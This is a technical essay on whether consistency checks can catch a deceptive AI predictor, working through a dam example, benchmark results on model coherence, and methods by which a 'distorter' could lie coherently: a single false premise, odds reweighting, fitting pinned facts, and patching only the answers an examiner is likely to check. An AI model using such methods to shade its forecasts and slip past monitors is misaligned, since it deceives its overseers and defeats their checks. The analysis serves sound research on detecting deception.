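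Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, checked all of a model's answers together for contradictions. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges. These ranges and their combinations make 14 events, and the models estimated the probability of each in a separate session. A linear program then found the largest profit per dollar staked that a bettor could guarantee. This profit also equals the smallest correction that would make the answers coherent, measured by the answer that moves furthest. The average was 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, so moving each answer by at most 0.2 percentage points would have been enough on a typical day. For Mistral Small 3.2 it was 0.199, or about 20 points.

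Andrews and Sarkar studied GPT-OSS-120B more closely and found that its contradictions grew when they added questions linking two stocks or several days. An irrelevant note in the prompt could increase the contradictions tenfold. One of the most harmful notes was a remark that the user's gut feeling was around 70%. Randomness was not the main cause, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs. When the model received all 14 questions together, the contradictions almost disappeared.

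Their method also shows how much the examiner has to compute, because the linear program has to cover every possible outcome. Four days of returns, each sorted into one of four ranges, make 256 outcomes, which is easy to handle, but 30 days would make about 10^18.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested a harder kind of link in seven recent models. One of the prompts describes the track records of several news sources and their current reports on whether a textile plant will close. In separate calls, the model estimates the chance of closure, the chance that one of the sources is careful, the chance of closure if that source is careful, and the chance of closure if it is careless. The correct answers are 30.7% for closure, 25.8% for a careful source, 11.4% for closure if the source is careful and 37.4% if it is careless. These are consistent, since 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.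 Potash calculated the same sum from the model's answers and measured, in log-odds, how far it was from the model's direct estimate of closure.

He asked some questions in three wordings to separate persistent contradictions, where the gap remains under every wording, from instability in the model, where the gap varies around zero as the wording changes. Averaging would help with the instability.

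| Model | Average gap | Wording noise | Persistent gap | Average lean | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | −0.01 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | +0.01 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | +0.08 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | +0.05 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | −0.11 | 4,400 |
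| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | −0.07 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | +0.14 | 1,100 |

The average gaps of the best two models correspond to less than two percentage points. The persistent gaps are less certain because they come from only 83 cases, and Potash could rule out a gap of zero for just four models (GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku). All seven models did almost perfectly when the prompt stated every probability and the problem was plain calculation. They did worst when the evidence was verbal and the claim had several parts, and Haiku's average gap rose to 0.80 in those cases.

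Longer reasoning didn't make the answers more coherent. DeepSeek wrote about 40 times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol and had a larger gap. When one wording of a question led a model to reason for longer, the gap was no smaller. Along with the effect of showing GPT-OSS-120B all its questions at once, this suggests that coherence depends more on whether a model considers the linked questions than on how long it reasons about each one. A stateless predictor receives the questions separately, so it would have to think of the linked ones itself.

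### Telling a lie from an ordinary contradiction

A distorter only has to avoid contradictions that are unusual for a predictor of its kind. For example, the local patch at the dam lowers the chance of an overflow from 16.4% to 5%, which puts the shaded answer 1.32 in log-odds away from the one implied by the answers about the gate. This gap is about 16 times the average for GPT-6.1 Sol, but less than four times the average for Haiku and less than twice Haiku's average on the hardest questions. The comparison is rough, because Potash used only events with probabilities between 10% and 90%.

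A smaller lie could pass for an ordinary error. If the operators evacuated the campsite only when the risk was above 15%, the distorter could keep it open by reporting 15% instead of 16.4%. The gap would be 0.11, which is normal even for Claude Opus 5.5. A distorter that altered its answers only in borderline cases would never have to contradict itself conspicuously.

A goal-directed predictor would, however, shift all its answers in the same direction. Suppose the gaps in an honest predictor's answers have a standard deviation of 0.5. The average of 400 gaps would then have a standard deviation of only 0.025, so a constant lean of 0.11 would be easy to detect. But a lean doesn't prove that a predictor has a goal. Haiku's direct answers were 0.14 too high on average, and Gemini's were 0.32 too low on verbal questions about claims with several parts.

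The examiner therefore needs a comparison in which only the distorter's interests differ. For example, it could ask the same questions about similar dams with no campsite downstream. An honest predictor should show about the same bias there, while a distorter that wants to keep campsites open would have no reason to distort its answers. To choose such a comparison, the examiner needs some idea of what the distorter wants.

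## Can one false premise supply a whole coherent false world?

A predictor that answers conditional questions well has most of what it needs to lie coherently. It can choose one false premise, silently add it to the context of every question, and answer honestly given that premise. In the dam example, the distorter might pretend that an inspector passed the gate this afternoon. Suppose the inspector passes every working gate but also 15.6% of faulty ones. The odds of a fault are 0.3 to 0.7 before the inspection, and the pass multiplies them by 0.156, which lowers the probability of a fault from 30% to 6.25%. This produces the gate lie, in which the chance of an overflow is 5% and the campsite stays open.

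These answers can't contradict one another, because they all come from a single weighting of possible worlds. The distorter doesn't have to work out which answers are linked to its target answer, because the ordinary calculation already accounts for those links. It also doesn't have to remember earlier questions. It adds the same premise every time, so it only has to store that one sentence.

A single false premise can also account for a very large number of false answers. In the mental-health example of Bengio and colleagues, the guardrail has to wrongly judge 10,000 turns safe. They suppose that 1% of predictors with a similar loss would make any given one of these errors. If the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 10^−20000. They say this figure is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. But suppose a predictor falsely believes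 that a clinician reads every reply before the user sees it. It might then approve all 10,000 turns for that reason, and if 1% of predictors held that belief, about 1% would make all the errors. A shared premise could also make the harmful errors line up with the directions in which predictors of equal loss vary most, and Bengio and colleagues concede that dangerous predictors might not be so rare in that case.

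An examiner can still ask about the false premise itself. To stay consistent, the distorter has to answer that a clinician reads the replies, but the company running the chatbot knows that nobody does. A distorter would do better with a premise that nobody can check.

The distorter also has to avoid premises that are too definite. If it assumed that the gate works, it would put the chance of an overflow at 2%. But if the examiner then asked what would happen if the gate were faulty, no world would fit both that condition and the premise, so the distorter would have no answer. The inspector's report doesn't cause this problem, because he sometimes misses a fault and the gate could still be faulty.

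### Lying without a story

The distorter can do without the inspector and change the weights of the worlds directly. If P(w) is the honest probability of a world w, the false probability is

P′(w) = P(w) × g(w) / Z,

where g(w) is a weight that the distorter chooses and Z is the sum of P(w) × g(w) over all worlds, which makes the new probabilities add up to one. Conditioning on a premise is the special case where g is 1 in the worlds where the premise holds and 0 in the others. For the inspector's report, g is 1 if the gate works and 0.156 if it is faulty.

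Suppose the distorter has simulated 1,000 worlds, each covering one night at the dam, and the reservoir overflows in 164 of them. To report a 5% chance of an overflow, it gives each of those 164 worlds a weight of 0.305, for a total of 50, and each of the other 836 a weight of 1.136, for a total of 950. It then answers every question by adding up weights instead of counting worlds. The alarm sounds in 74.0% of the worlds with an overflow and 22.56% of the worlds without one, so the chance it reports for an alarm is 0.05 × 0.740 + 0.95 × 0.2256 = 0.251, down from 0.31.

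Only the ratio between the two weights matters, and here it is 0.268. In any context, the shaded odds of an overflow are the honest odds times 0.268. If the alarm has sounded, for example, the probability drops from 39.2% to 14.7%. The chance that a faulty gate is to blame for an overflow stays at 91.5%, because the reweighting preserves the relative probabilities of the worlds with an overflow. These are the same answers the distorter got by altering three numbers in two tables to keep those backward answers accurate. The reweighting changes the answers to 13 of the 27 questions about the dam's three events.

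A distorter could apply this rule to any honest predictor without knowing how the predictor works. Suppose the question is how likely A is in context x. The distorter asks the honest predictor three things: how likely an overflow is in that context, how likely A is if there is an overflow, and how likely A is if there isn't. It then combines the three answers:

P′(A given x) = [0.268 × P(A and O given x) + P(A and not O given x)] / [0.268 × P(O given x) + P(not O given x)].

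Lying coherently therefore takes at most about three times as much computation as answering honestly, provided the honest answers are coherent. If the honest predictor's answers sometimes contradict each other, the distorter's will too.

A distorter that can see inside the network may need even less computation. Jacobs (2018), in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, describes the computer scientist Judea Pearl's method for handling uncertain evidence. The method adds one event to a Bayesian network, treats that event as observed, and then applies the usual methods of inference. The distorter could add an imaginary event whose only direct cause is the overflow and which is 0.268 times as likely to happen with an overflow as without one. Adding one event with a single cause doesn't raise the treewidth of any network that has arrows, so for the river with 100 dams the computation would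 still grow only in proportion to the number of dams.

The distorter does lose one shortcut. An honest predictor can delete the overflow before it answers a question about the alarm, because the overflow is barren. Once the overflow carries a weight, it affects the alarm's probability and has to stay in the calculation. In a model of the whole world, many questions would still have nothing to do with the dam's overflow, but the distorter would have to find out which ones.

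### The smallest coherent lie

The weights 0.305 and 1.136 follow a rule that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed for changing one's mind. Someone who adopts a new probability for O should keep all probabilities conditional on O, and on not O, as they were:

P′(A) = P′(O) × P(A given O) + P′(not O) × P(A given not O).

Jeffrey's rule sets the new probability directly, whereas Pearl's method sets how much the evidence changes the odds. Jacobs shows how much the choice matters with a test for a disease that 1% of people have. The test is positive for 90% of people with the disease and 5% of people without it. Someone reads the result in bad light and is 80% sure that it is positive. Under Jeffrey's rule, the probability of a positive result becomes 80%, and the probability of disease becomes 12%. Pearl's method multiplies the odds of a positive result by four (80/20), which raises its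 probability from about 6% to only 20%, and the probability of disease becomes 3%.

A distorter that must get under a threshold needs a particular final number, so it would choose its target by Jeffrey's rule. It can then calculate the ratio that reaches the target and use Pearl's method with that ratio from then on. *Learning from What's Right and Learning from What's Wrong* notes that each rule can be expressed in terms of the other. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) finds that Pearl's method generally needs one inference where Jeffrey's rule needs several, so the conversion is worthwhile, although amortized inference narrows the gap.

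Among coherent lies that set P(O) to 5%, the one given by Jeffrey's rule is closest to the honest answers. Closeness is usually measured by relative entropy, which is the natural logarithm of each world's false probability divided by its honest probability, averaged using the false probabilities. One part of the total comes from the change in P(O), and the 5% target fixes it at 0.062. The rest comes from changes among the worlds with an overflow and among the worlds without one. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if the worlds within each group keep their proportions, as they do under Jeffrey's rule. *Learning from What's Right and Learning from What's Wrong* (2021) cites a general version of this result. The lie given by Jeffrey's rule therefore has a relative entropy of 0.062, compared with 0.098 for the overflow lie and 0.176 for the gate lie.

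If the honest probabilities are accurate, the evidence that an examiner can get against a lie from records of real nights depends on the average of the same logarithms, weighted by those probabilities. Jeffrey's rule also minimizes this average. The examiner would need complete records from about 52 comparable nights before the records favored the honest answers over the Jeffrey's rule lie by 100 to 1. The examiner would need 36 nights for the overflow lie and 17 for the gate lie.

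But the closest lie can be hard to explain. The reweighted answers give a 21.2% chance of an overflow if the gate is faulty, although faulty gates have led to overflows half the time in the past. The distorter is predicting good luck, without claiming that the dam has a spillway or that anyone has repaired it. If the records show ten overflows on 20 nights with a faulty gate, the chance of seeing at least that many at a rate of 21.2% is about 1 in 250. That is less unlikely than the 1 in 28,000 for the overflow lie, but the distorter has no cause to offer for the lower rate.

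### Pinned facts around the lie

The reweighting lowers the chance of an alarm from 31% to 25.1%. Across 200 dams in the same condition, that means about 50 expected alarms instead of 62. At the lower rate, 62 or more alarms would occur by chance about one time in 30, so an examiner with a single night's records would be suspicious but not sure. With several nights of records, the alarm rate becomes a pinned fact, and the distorter has to find a false world in which the probability of an overflow is 5% but that of an alarm is still 31%.

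One way to find it is iterative proportional fitting, which *Iterated proportional fitting procedure and infinite products of stochastic matrices* (2016) describes for a table that must have given row and column totals. The procedure rescales the rows to get their totals right, then the columns, then the rows again. The distorter can do the same with its worlds:

1. It reweights the worlds so that overflows have a probability of 5%. The alarm falls to 25.1%.
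2. It reweights them so that the alarm returns to 31%. This pushes overflows up to 5.8%.
3. It corrects overflows to 5% again, and the alarm slips to 30.6%.
4. It corrects the alarm, and overflows rise to 5.04%.

The errors soon become negligible, leaving one fixed weight for overflows and another for alarms, which the distorter can multiply together in every world. The distorter has to repeat the updates because, as Jacobs points out, the result of updating by Jeffrey's rule depends on the order of the updates. Order doesn't matter with Pearl's method, so the distorter can apply the weights in any order once it has found them.

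*I-Divergence Geometry of Distributions* (Csiszar, 1975) defines the I-projection as the distribution that, among all those satisfying a set of constraints, has the least relative entropy from a given starting distribution. The distorter is looking for the I-projection of the honest distribution, with the pinned facts and the shaded answer as constraints. The table shows the I-projection as the examiner learns more about the dam.

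| What the examiner can check | Faulty gate | Alarm | Overflow, if the gate is faulty | Overflow, if the gate works | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.6% | 25.1% | 21.2% | 0.5% | 0.062 |
| How often alarms sound | 25.0% | 31% | 18.6% | 0.5% | 0.071 |
| Also how often gates are faulty, and how alarms respond to each kind of gate | 30% | 31% | 15.8% | 0.4% | 0.084 |
| Also how often working gates lead to overflows | 30% | 31% | 12% | 2% | 0.098 |
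| Also how often faulty gates lead to overflows | – | – | – | – | No coherent lie |

Each new fact forces the false world to differ more from the honest one. The facts also increasingly confine the lie to the one mechanism that the examiner hasn't checked, until it becomes the overflow lie. One more fact then makes the lie impossible, because the pinned answers together imply that P(O) is 16.4%.

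In this small example, lies further from the honest answers don't necessarily take more computation. The overflow lie in the fourth row is further away than any of the lies above it, yet it is the easiest to use because the distorter changes only one number in one table. The pinned facts make this lie easier to detect but no harder to calculate.

If no solution exists, the fitting procedure never settles. Suppose a sensor below the dam gets wet exactly when the reservoir overflows, and the examiner knows that it gets wet on 16.4% of nights. When the distorter reweights the worlds to lower the overflow rate to 5%, the rate of wet-sensor nights also falls to 5%. Restoring that rate to 16.4% brings the overflow rate back to 16.4%, and the cycle repeats. To satisfy both figures, the false world would have to include nights with a wet sensor and no overflow. The honest distribution gives such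 nights zero probability, and reweighting can't change that because it only multiplies existing probabilities.

With many pinned facts, even finding out whether a coherent lie exists can be hard. This problem is called probabilistic satisfiability, and having an honest answer that fits the facts may not help solve it. Suppose each pinned fact has the form "either the reservoir overflows tonight or this condition of a puzzle holds", with a probability of 100%. A world with an overflow satisfies them all. But a distorter that wants to report a 5% chance of overflow also needs worlds without one, and in those worlds every condition of the puzzle must hold. It can't find such a world without solving the puzzle. Ordinary facts about dams are unlikely to be this hard to satisfy, but they aren't guaranteed to be easy.

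When a solution does exist, the amount of computation depends on the kind of facts that surround the lie. A fact about a single event, such as the alarm rate, adds one weight on that event. Fitting 1,000 such facts might take 20 rounds of one inference per fact, or 20,000 inferences in all, but the distorter needs to do this only once. Peng and Ding's *Modifying Bayesian Networks by Probability Constraints* extends the fitting procedure to change a network's own tables so that they meet a set of constraints and stay as close as possible to the original distribution. A distorter with such tables could answer questions from them directly.

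Keeping a lie consistent with facts about several events together can require more computation on every question. Suppose the examiner knows how often each pair among 21 dams overflows on the same night, and the lie would disturb all of these figures. The distorter then needs a weight for each of the 210 pairs to correct them, which ties every dam to every other. When an exact method eliminates the first dam, it leaves a table over the remaining 20, with about a million entries. An honest predictor would never need a table that size if its model had the simple shape of the river. The extra computation for lying can therefore range from almost nothing to exponential in the number of facts, depending on how the examiner's records connect the events.

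### Premises that are hard to believe

The distorter with 1,000 simulated nights lost very little accuracy by reweighting them. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) describes how the loss depends on the average squared weight. Here that average is 1.095, so the weighted nights are about as informative as 1,000/1.095 = 913 unweighted ones.

An improbable premise requires many more samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that an accurate estimate from reweighted samples needs roughly e^D samples, where D is the relative entropy of the target distribution relative to the sampling distribution. The reweighting that brings overflows down to 5% has D = 0.062, so e^D is only about 1.06. If the distorter conditions on a premise with honest probability p, then D = ln(1/p) and about 1/p samples are needed. A premise with one chance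 in a million therefore takes about a million simulated worlds to produce one usable world. Accuracy may also improve slowly after that. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), which applies the result to rare events, derives an error bound that shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many samples.

A distorter that hides a small risk avoids this difficulty, which is a problem for a guardrail. When it lowers the risk of an outage from 5% to 2%, it shifts weight toward worlds without an outage. Those worlds are already most likely under an honest prediction, so its sample includes plenty of them. Lies are harder to keep consistent when they deny something nearly certain or promote something far-fetched. For example, if a distorter raised a risk from 0.1% to 50%, on average only one of its 1,000 sampled worlds would contain the event, so everything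 it reported about the event would depend on the details of that world.

Separate lies can also be improbable when taken together. If the distorter slightly distorts its answers about overflow at 100 unrelated dams, the relative entropies add up to 6.2, and a sampler that simulates all the dams together needs about 500 times as many worlds as an honest one. The sampler can avoid this by simulating each dam separately, but only because the dams are unrelated.

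The false premise also has to keep working when new evidence arrives, because a coherent distorter updates on it just as a coherent predictor does. If the alarm sounds, the chance of an overflow rises to 18.7% under the gate lie and 14.7% under the reweighting. Both are above the 5% threshold, so the operators would evacuate the campsite on the nights when it was most in danger. To keep it open even then, the distorter must multiply the odds of an overflow by 0.082 instead of 0.268. Its estimate for an ordinary night, when nobody knows about the alarm, then falls to 1.6%. For 200 dams that means about three overflows, when the honest estimate is 33, so a lie strong enough to keep the campsite open after an alarm is conspicuous in other contexts.

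Far-fetched premises pose another problem for a trained network, because its training data may contain few examples like them. Bengio and colleagues expect fast, single-pass answers to be brittle outside the training distribution. Reweighting can also make small mistakes look large. For example, if the distorter multiplies the odds of a rare event by 999, an honest 0.1% becomes 50%. If a change of wording moves the honest estimate to 0.2%, the distorted answer jumps to 67%. The contradiction is no bigger in log-odds, but an examiner who bets against the answers, as Paleka and colleagues do, would measure a much larger one.

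### One model or many separate answers

All of these methods assume that the distorter can calculate its answers from a single model. The opposite extreme would be a predictor that had learned each answer separately, as a list with a number for every question. In the larger version of the dam example, a faulty gate has ten symptoms and may cause an overflow. This gives 2,125,764 questions that ask about one of the twelve events while treating each of the others as true, false or unknown. Shading the overflow by a fixed ratio changes about 433,000 of the answers. A distorter with a shared model can make all these changes by altering one number, while a distorter with a list has to alter each entry separately by the right amount.

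One advantage of the list for a distorter is that changing one answer doesn't accidentally change others. In a shared model, a lie about the overflow also lowers the alarm rate, and the distorter has to correct this if the alarm rate must stay fixed. With the list, the alarm rate stays at 31% until someone edits it, though the answers that connect it to the overflow may then be incoherent.

The Scientist AI Predictor would fall between these extremes. Bengio and colleagues define a predictor as a function that assigns a number to each question, and their training loss is a weighted average of a separate loss for each question. This doesn't force the answers to come from one distribution. But they also require shared mechanisms and expect each fact to have a single representation, which would tie many answers together. If they are right, this will make the honest predictor more coherent, but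 it will also reduce the number of changes needed to produce a coherent lie. That weakens their claim that the constraints behind accuracy make coordinated deception costly, at least when it comes to computing the answers. Their argument would have to rest on training being unlikely to introduce the false premise.

Comparing the predictor's fast and slow answers might expose a lie that affects only one of them. Suppose a predictor has a false estimate of 6.25% for a faulty gate but learned its fast answer about the overflow separately. Its fast answer is 16.4%. Its slow answer, which averages over the state of the gate after the Explainer proposes it as a relevant fact, is 5%. To hide the difference, the distorter would also need to distort the fast answer, and do the same for every other question where an examiner might compare the two. Honest fast and slow answers will also differ somewhat,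 since the slow method exists to correct the fast one, so the examiner would have to know how large those differences usually are.

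## Is it enough to alter only the answers likely to be checked?

Once the examiner has established enough facts, some lies can't be made fully consistent with them. A predictor could still tell one of these lies by altering only the answers the examiner is likely to check, so that those answers agree.

Suppose the examiner at the dam knows that 30% of nights have a faulty gate, 31% have an alarm and 16.4% have an overflow. The examiner also knows that a faulty gate coincides with an alarm on 24% of nights and with an overflow on 15%. The distorter wants the campsite to stay open even after an alarm, so it has to bring the reported chance of an overflow after an alarm below 5%. It reports that the two coincide on 1.5% of nights instead of 12.1%, and adjusts its answers for an alarm without an overflow and an overflow without an alarm to match. The reported chance is then 0.015/0.31 = 4.8%.

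An examiner who compares only two of the three events at a time will find the distorter's answers coherent. But the 24% of nights and the 15% of nights all fall within the 30% with a faulty gate, so they must overlap on at least 24 + 15 − 30 = 9% of nights. The chance of an overflow after an alarm must therefore be at least 29%, so no false world model could produce the distorter's answers.

### Three statements that always differ

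Suppose a predictor assigns a probability of 50% to each of three statements, and also gives a probability of 100% that any two of them differ, meaning that one is true and the other false. Its answers about any one pair are coherent, because a coin toss could decide which of the two statements is true. But there are only two truth values, so at least two of the three statements must agree, and at most two of the three pairs can differ. The probabilities that the pairs differ can therefore add up to at most 2. The predictor's add up to 3, so its answers about the three pairs are incoherent when taken together.

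Liang, Spekkens and Wiseman (2010), in *Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer*, trace this example to a story that the mathematician Ernst Specker published in 1960. A seer shows each of his daughter's suitors three closed boxes and asks which ones contain a gem. He then makes the suitor open two boxes he has marked as both full or both empty. A random guess should be right a quarter of the time, but one box always turns out full and the other empty. The trick works only if nobody can open the third box. Liang and his coauthors are interested in the story because quantum physics also has measurements that nobody can make together.

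An examiner can ask a predictor about all three statements at once. There are eight combinations of true and false, and in each, at least two statements are both true or both false. To match its pair answers, the predictor would have to give every combination a probability of 0%, but the eight probabilities must add up to 100%.

The pair answers don't reveal this because they could come from a weighting with negative weights. One such weighting gives 25% to each of the six worlds where one statement differs from the other two, and −25% to each of the two worlds where all three agree. The weights add up to 100%. The chance that the first two statements are both true is 25% − 25% = 0, as the predictor says, and no question about two statements produces a negative answer. *SOS lower bounds with hard constraints* (2018) calls a weighting like this a pseudodistribution, which may contain negative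 weights but passes a specified set of tests that a real distribution would pass.

Longer loops make the contradiction harder to notice. Liang and colleagues also consider a ring with an odd number of boxes, where a suitor can open only two neighboring boxes together and always finds one full and one empty. With 101 boxes, the probabilities that neighbors differ add up to 101, but coherent answers could total at most 100. Lowering each answer by one percentage point would make them coherent, so an examiner who allows an error of one point in every answer has to accept the original answers.

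### How many statements must the examiner check together?

Wainwright and Jordan (2008), in *Graphical Models, Exponential Families, and Variational Inference*, describe the gap between the two kinds of consistency geometrically. They treat a full list of answers about single statements and pairs as a point, with one coordinate per answer. The marginal polytope is the set of points that some probability distribution could produce, so it contains the coherent lists. The local polytope is the set of points where each pair has a proper probability table that agrees with the answers for its two statements. It contains the whole marginal polytope and also impossible points, such as the answers for the three statements that always differ.

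The two sets are the same if the pairs form a tree, meaning that lines drawn between the statements in each pair never make a loop. The dam shows why. If the examiner asks about the gate with the alarm and the gate with the overflow, we can construct a distribution by multiplying the two pair answers and dividing by the answer for the gate, which they share:

P(F, S and O) = P(F and S) × P(F and O) / P(F) = 0.24 × 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.12.

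Repeating this calculation for the other seven combinations gives a complete and coherent distribution. The calculation also works with false numbers, as long as both pairs imply the same probability for the gate. So if the examiner's questions form a tree, a distorter can avoid contradiction by making neighboring answers agree. Asking about the alarm and the overflow together closes a loop, and the examiner could then catch the 1.5% answer. The distorter's safety depends on the structure of the questions, so this loop matters even though the dam's causes form a tree.

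An examiner can check a long loop of statements without asking about all of them in one question. Take a ring of five statements where neighbors are certain to differ. Statements 1 and 3 both differ from 2, so they must agree with each other. Statement 4 differs from 3, so it must also differ from 1. But 4 and 1 both differ from 5, so they must agree, which is a contradiction. Each step involves only three statements, although the examiner has to ask about some that aren't neighbors. Wainwright and Jordan prove that if the questions form a network of treewidth t, consistency on groups of t + 1 statements is enough. Any ring has a treewidth of 2, so groups of three are enough. A square grid of 400 sites needs groups of about 21, each with roughly two million combinations.

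An examiner who doesn't know the right shape could check every group of at most k statements. *Lower bounds for CSP refutation by SDP hierarchies* (2016) defines this condition exactly. The predictor must give a probability distribution for each group, and summing that distribution over some of the group's statements must give the distribution for the statements that remain. Raising k gives a series of stricter conditions, called the Sherali-Adams hierarchy.

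An answer list that meets the condition can't contain a contradiction within any group of k statements. Facts supposed in a question count toward k. *Approximating CSPs with Outliers* (2022) explains that the answers stay consistent after some statements are fixed, but only for smaller groups. With k = 10, for example, a question that supposes four facts leaves room for six more statements.

Even a very large k doesn't guarantee coherence. Suppose a predictor is asked about 101 statements and says that every group of 100 is certain to contain an odd number of true ones, with all such combinations equally likely. Any 99 of the statements then behave like independent coin tosses, so all the overlapping groups agree. But removing any one statement must always leave an odd number of true ones, which is possible only if all 101 statements have the same truth value. Each group of 100 would then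 contain either 100 true statements or none, and neither number is odd. So no joint distribution fits the answers, even though they are consistent for every group of 100. Facts about dams are unlikely to follow such a contrived pattern, but the example rules out a general guarantee for any k smaller than the number of statements.

Checking larger groups quickly takes much more computation. *Subexponential LPs Approximate Max-Cut* (2019) gives the size of the linear program for n statements, checked in groups of up to k, as roughly n raised to a power proportional to k. For 1,000 statements, the probability tables for all groups of up to three have about 1.3 billion entries, and there are more than 10^23 groups of ten.

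A distorter can use the same mathematics. If it knows which statements the examiner will use and the largest group the examiner will check, it can solve the linear program itself and find answers that pass, if any exist. It may find them even when the pinned facts allow no coherent lie, or when finding one would mean solving a hard puzzle. In those cases, altering only the answers likely to be checked can be easier than building a false world model, as long as the examiner never checks a larger group or tries a different kind of test.

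In one such test, the examiner counts each of the three statements as +1 if true and −1 if false, adds them up and squares the total. A square is never negative, so its average can't be either. The squares of the individual statements contribute 3 to the average. According to the predictor's answers, the product of each pair is always −1, so the three pairs contribute 2 × (−3) = −6. The answers therefore imply an average of −3, which is impossible, and the examiner can discover this from the pair answers alone.

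Conditions like this one define the sum-of-squares hierarchy. *An Approximate Cauchy-Schwarz Inequality and Improved Bounds for Sherali-Adams Refutation* (2026) describes them as global, because they apply to sums over all the statements at once, and notes that answers can satisfy the Sherali-Adams conditions without satisfying them. Inconsistent answers can still satisfy the sum-of-squares conditions. If the predictor said that any two of the three statements differ with probability 75%, the average square would be zero and the answers would pass, although no distribution allows more than two-thirds for all three pairs. The conditions rule out all inconsistent answers only at the top of the hierarchy, where, as *A Ihara-Bass Formula for Non-Boolean Matrices and Strong Refutations of Random CSPs* (2022) explains, every pseudo-distribution is a real one.

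An honest predictor can also produce answers that are consistent in pairs but not all together. The sum-product algorithm estimates probabilities by repeatedly passing summaries between neighboring events in a network. It is exact on a tree but can be wrong on a network with loops. Wainwright and Jordan construct a network of three events where the algorithm estimates that events 1 and 2 agree 80% of the time, 2 and 3 agree 80%, and 1 and 3 agree only 20%. This is impossible, because 1 and 3 can differ only when 2 differs from one of them, which happens at most 40% of the time. The correct figures for that network are about 65%, 65% and 35%. The algorithm has no goal, and its error comes from counting some evidence more than once.

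### Guessing the examiner's questions

A distorter with a local patch has to decide in advance which answers to alter. Among 1,000 statements there are 166,167,000 triples, and a single altered statement appears in 498,501 of them. An examiner who picked triples at random would therefore include that statement only three times in 1,000. But the examiner usually knows which answer the decision whether to evacuate the campsite depended on, and can concentrate on the triples that contain it.

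Suppose each of those 498,501 triples would expose the lie if the distorter left its answer alone, and the examiner picks 100 of them at random. If the distorter has altered 99% of them correctly, it has a 37% chance of escaping detection. For a 90% chance, it can leave only about 525 unaltered. Real triples vary a great deal in how much they reveal, so these figures exaggerate the danger. But a patch that must cover hundreds of thousands of answers is not small, and reweighting the possible worlds would change all those answers with one rule.

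A predictable examiner makes the distorter's task much easier. For example, if the examiner asked only for negations and paraphrases, the distorter would need to alter only those answers. The examiner should therefore draw questions from a large pool rather than a published checklist.

The distorter must also recognize which questions are linked to its lie. Suppose someone asks whether the park service will close a footpath tomorrow. The path runs below the dam, and the chance that it closes is 90% if the reservoir overflows and 5% if it doesn't. The honest estimate is

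0.164 × 0.90 + 0.836 × 0.05 = 18.94%.

To match a 5% chance of overflow, the distorter has to say 9.25% instead. The question doesn't mention the dam or water, so a crude filter for suspicious words would miss it.

The distorter can reliably test for a link by comparing the chance that the path closes if there is an overflow with the chance that it closes if there isn't. This requires inference, which gives 90% and 5%, the same numbers the distorter needs to calculate the coherent false answer. Once it has them, it gains almost nothing by using a patch instead of a false world model. A patch saves computation only if the distorter can decide with little computation which questions to leave alone, and then it will sometimes be wrong.

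Memory would help a distorter a great deal. Given the same three statements, a liar who remembered the conversation could say that 1 and 2 differ, then that 2 and 3 differ, and finally that 1 and 3 agree. If the questions came in another order, he could give a different pair as the one that agrees. He could claim that any two statements differ, unless his earlier answers had ruled it out. A stateless predictor has to settle all three answers beforehand. If it says that every pair differs, its answers contradict each other whatever order the examiner chooses, and the examiner can put the questions to separate copies of the predictor.

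Bengio and colleagues count statelessness as a further protection for this reason. But the examiner loses that protection by putting linked questions in the same context, because the distorter can then adjust its answers to fit one another.

### Getting around a patch

Sometimes an examiner can recover the honest answer without finding out which answers were altered. *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum, 1994) gives a method for doing this with programs that are right on most inputs and wrong on a few.

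Their simplest cases are linear functions, for which f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Suppose a program is meant to multiply a number by 37 and keep the last three digits. It works for every input from 0 to 999 except 200, for which it returns 0 instead of 400. To get the right answer, we choose a random number r, ask the program about x + r and about r, and subtract:

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

If r is 613, the program returns 81 for 813 and 681 for 613. The difference is −600, so we add 1,000 to bring it back into range and get 400. Only two values of r, 0 and 200, would make us use the faulty input, so the method has at most a 2 in 1,000 chance of failing. We can repeat the method with new random numbers and take the most common result.

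This works because x + r is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999. Neither input alone contains any information about x, so the program can't alter its answer only when we want to know about 200. A program that remembered the previous input could subtract one input from the other to find x.

The program doesn't have to be nearly perfect. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, considers one that is wrong on a fifth of its inputs. Each attempt calls the program on two inputs and so fails at most two-fifths of the time, so a majority vote over enough attempts will very probably give the right answer. Multiplying two numbers takes four calls per attempt, because both numbers have to be split at random. If the program is wrong on at most one input in 16, all four calls are right at least three-quarters of the time. Warmbrand's formula then gives 166 attempts for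 a failure rate of one in a million.

Correction requires the program to be right on most inputs, and the examiner can test this too. In one test, the examiner picks random numbers x and y and checks that the program's answers for x and y add up to its answer for x + y. A program with many unrelated errors will soon fail. But a program that multiplies by 38 instead of 37 passes every time, because multiplying by 38 is also linear. Warmbrand's guide therefore adds a second test, which checks that increasing the input by 1 increases the answer by 37.

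The program that multiplies by 38 is like a false world model, and the examiner can reject it only by checking it against a fact already known to be true. Self-correction works when wrong answers are rare exceptions, but here it would reliably recover the wrong answer because the program is consistently wrong.

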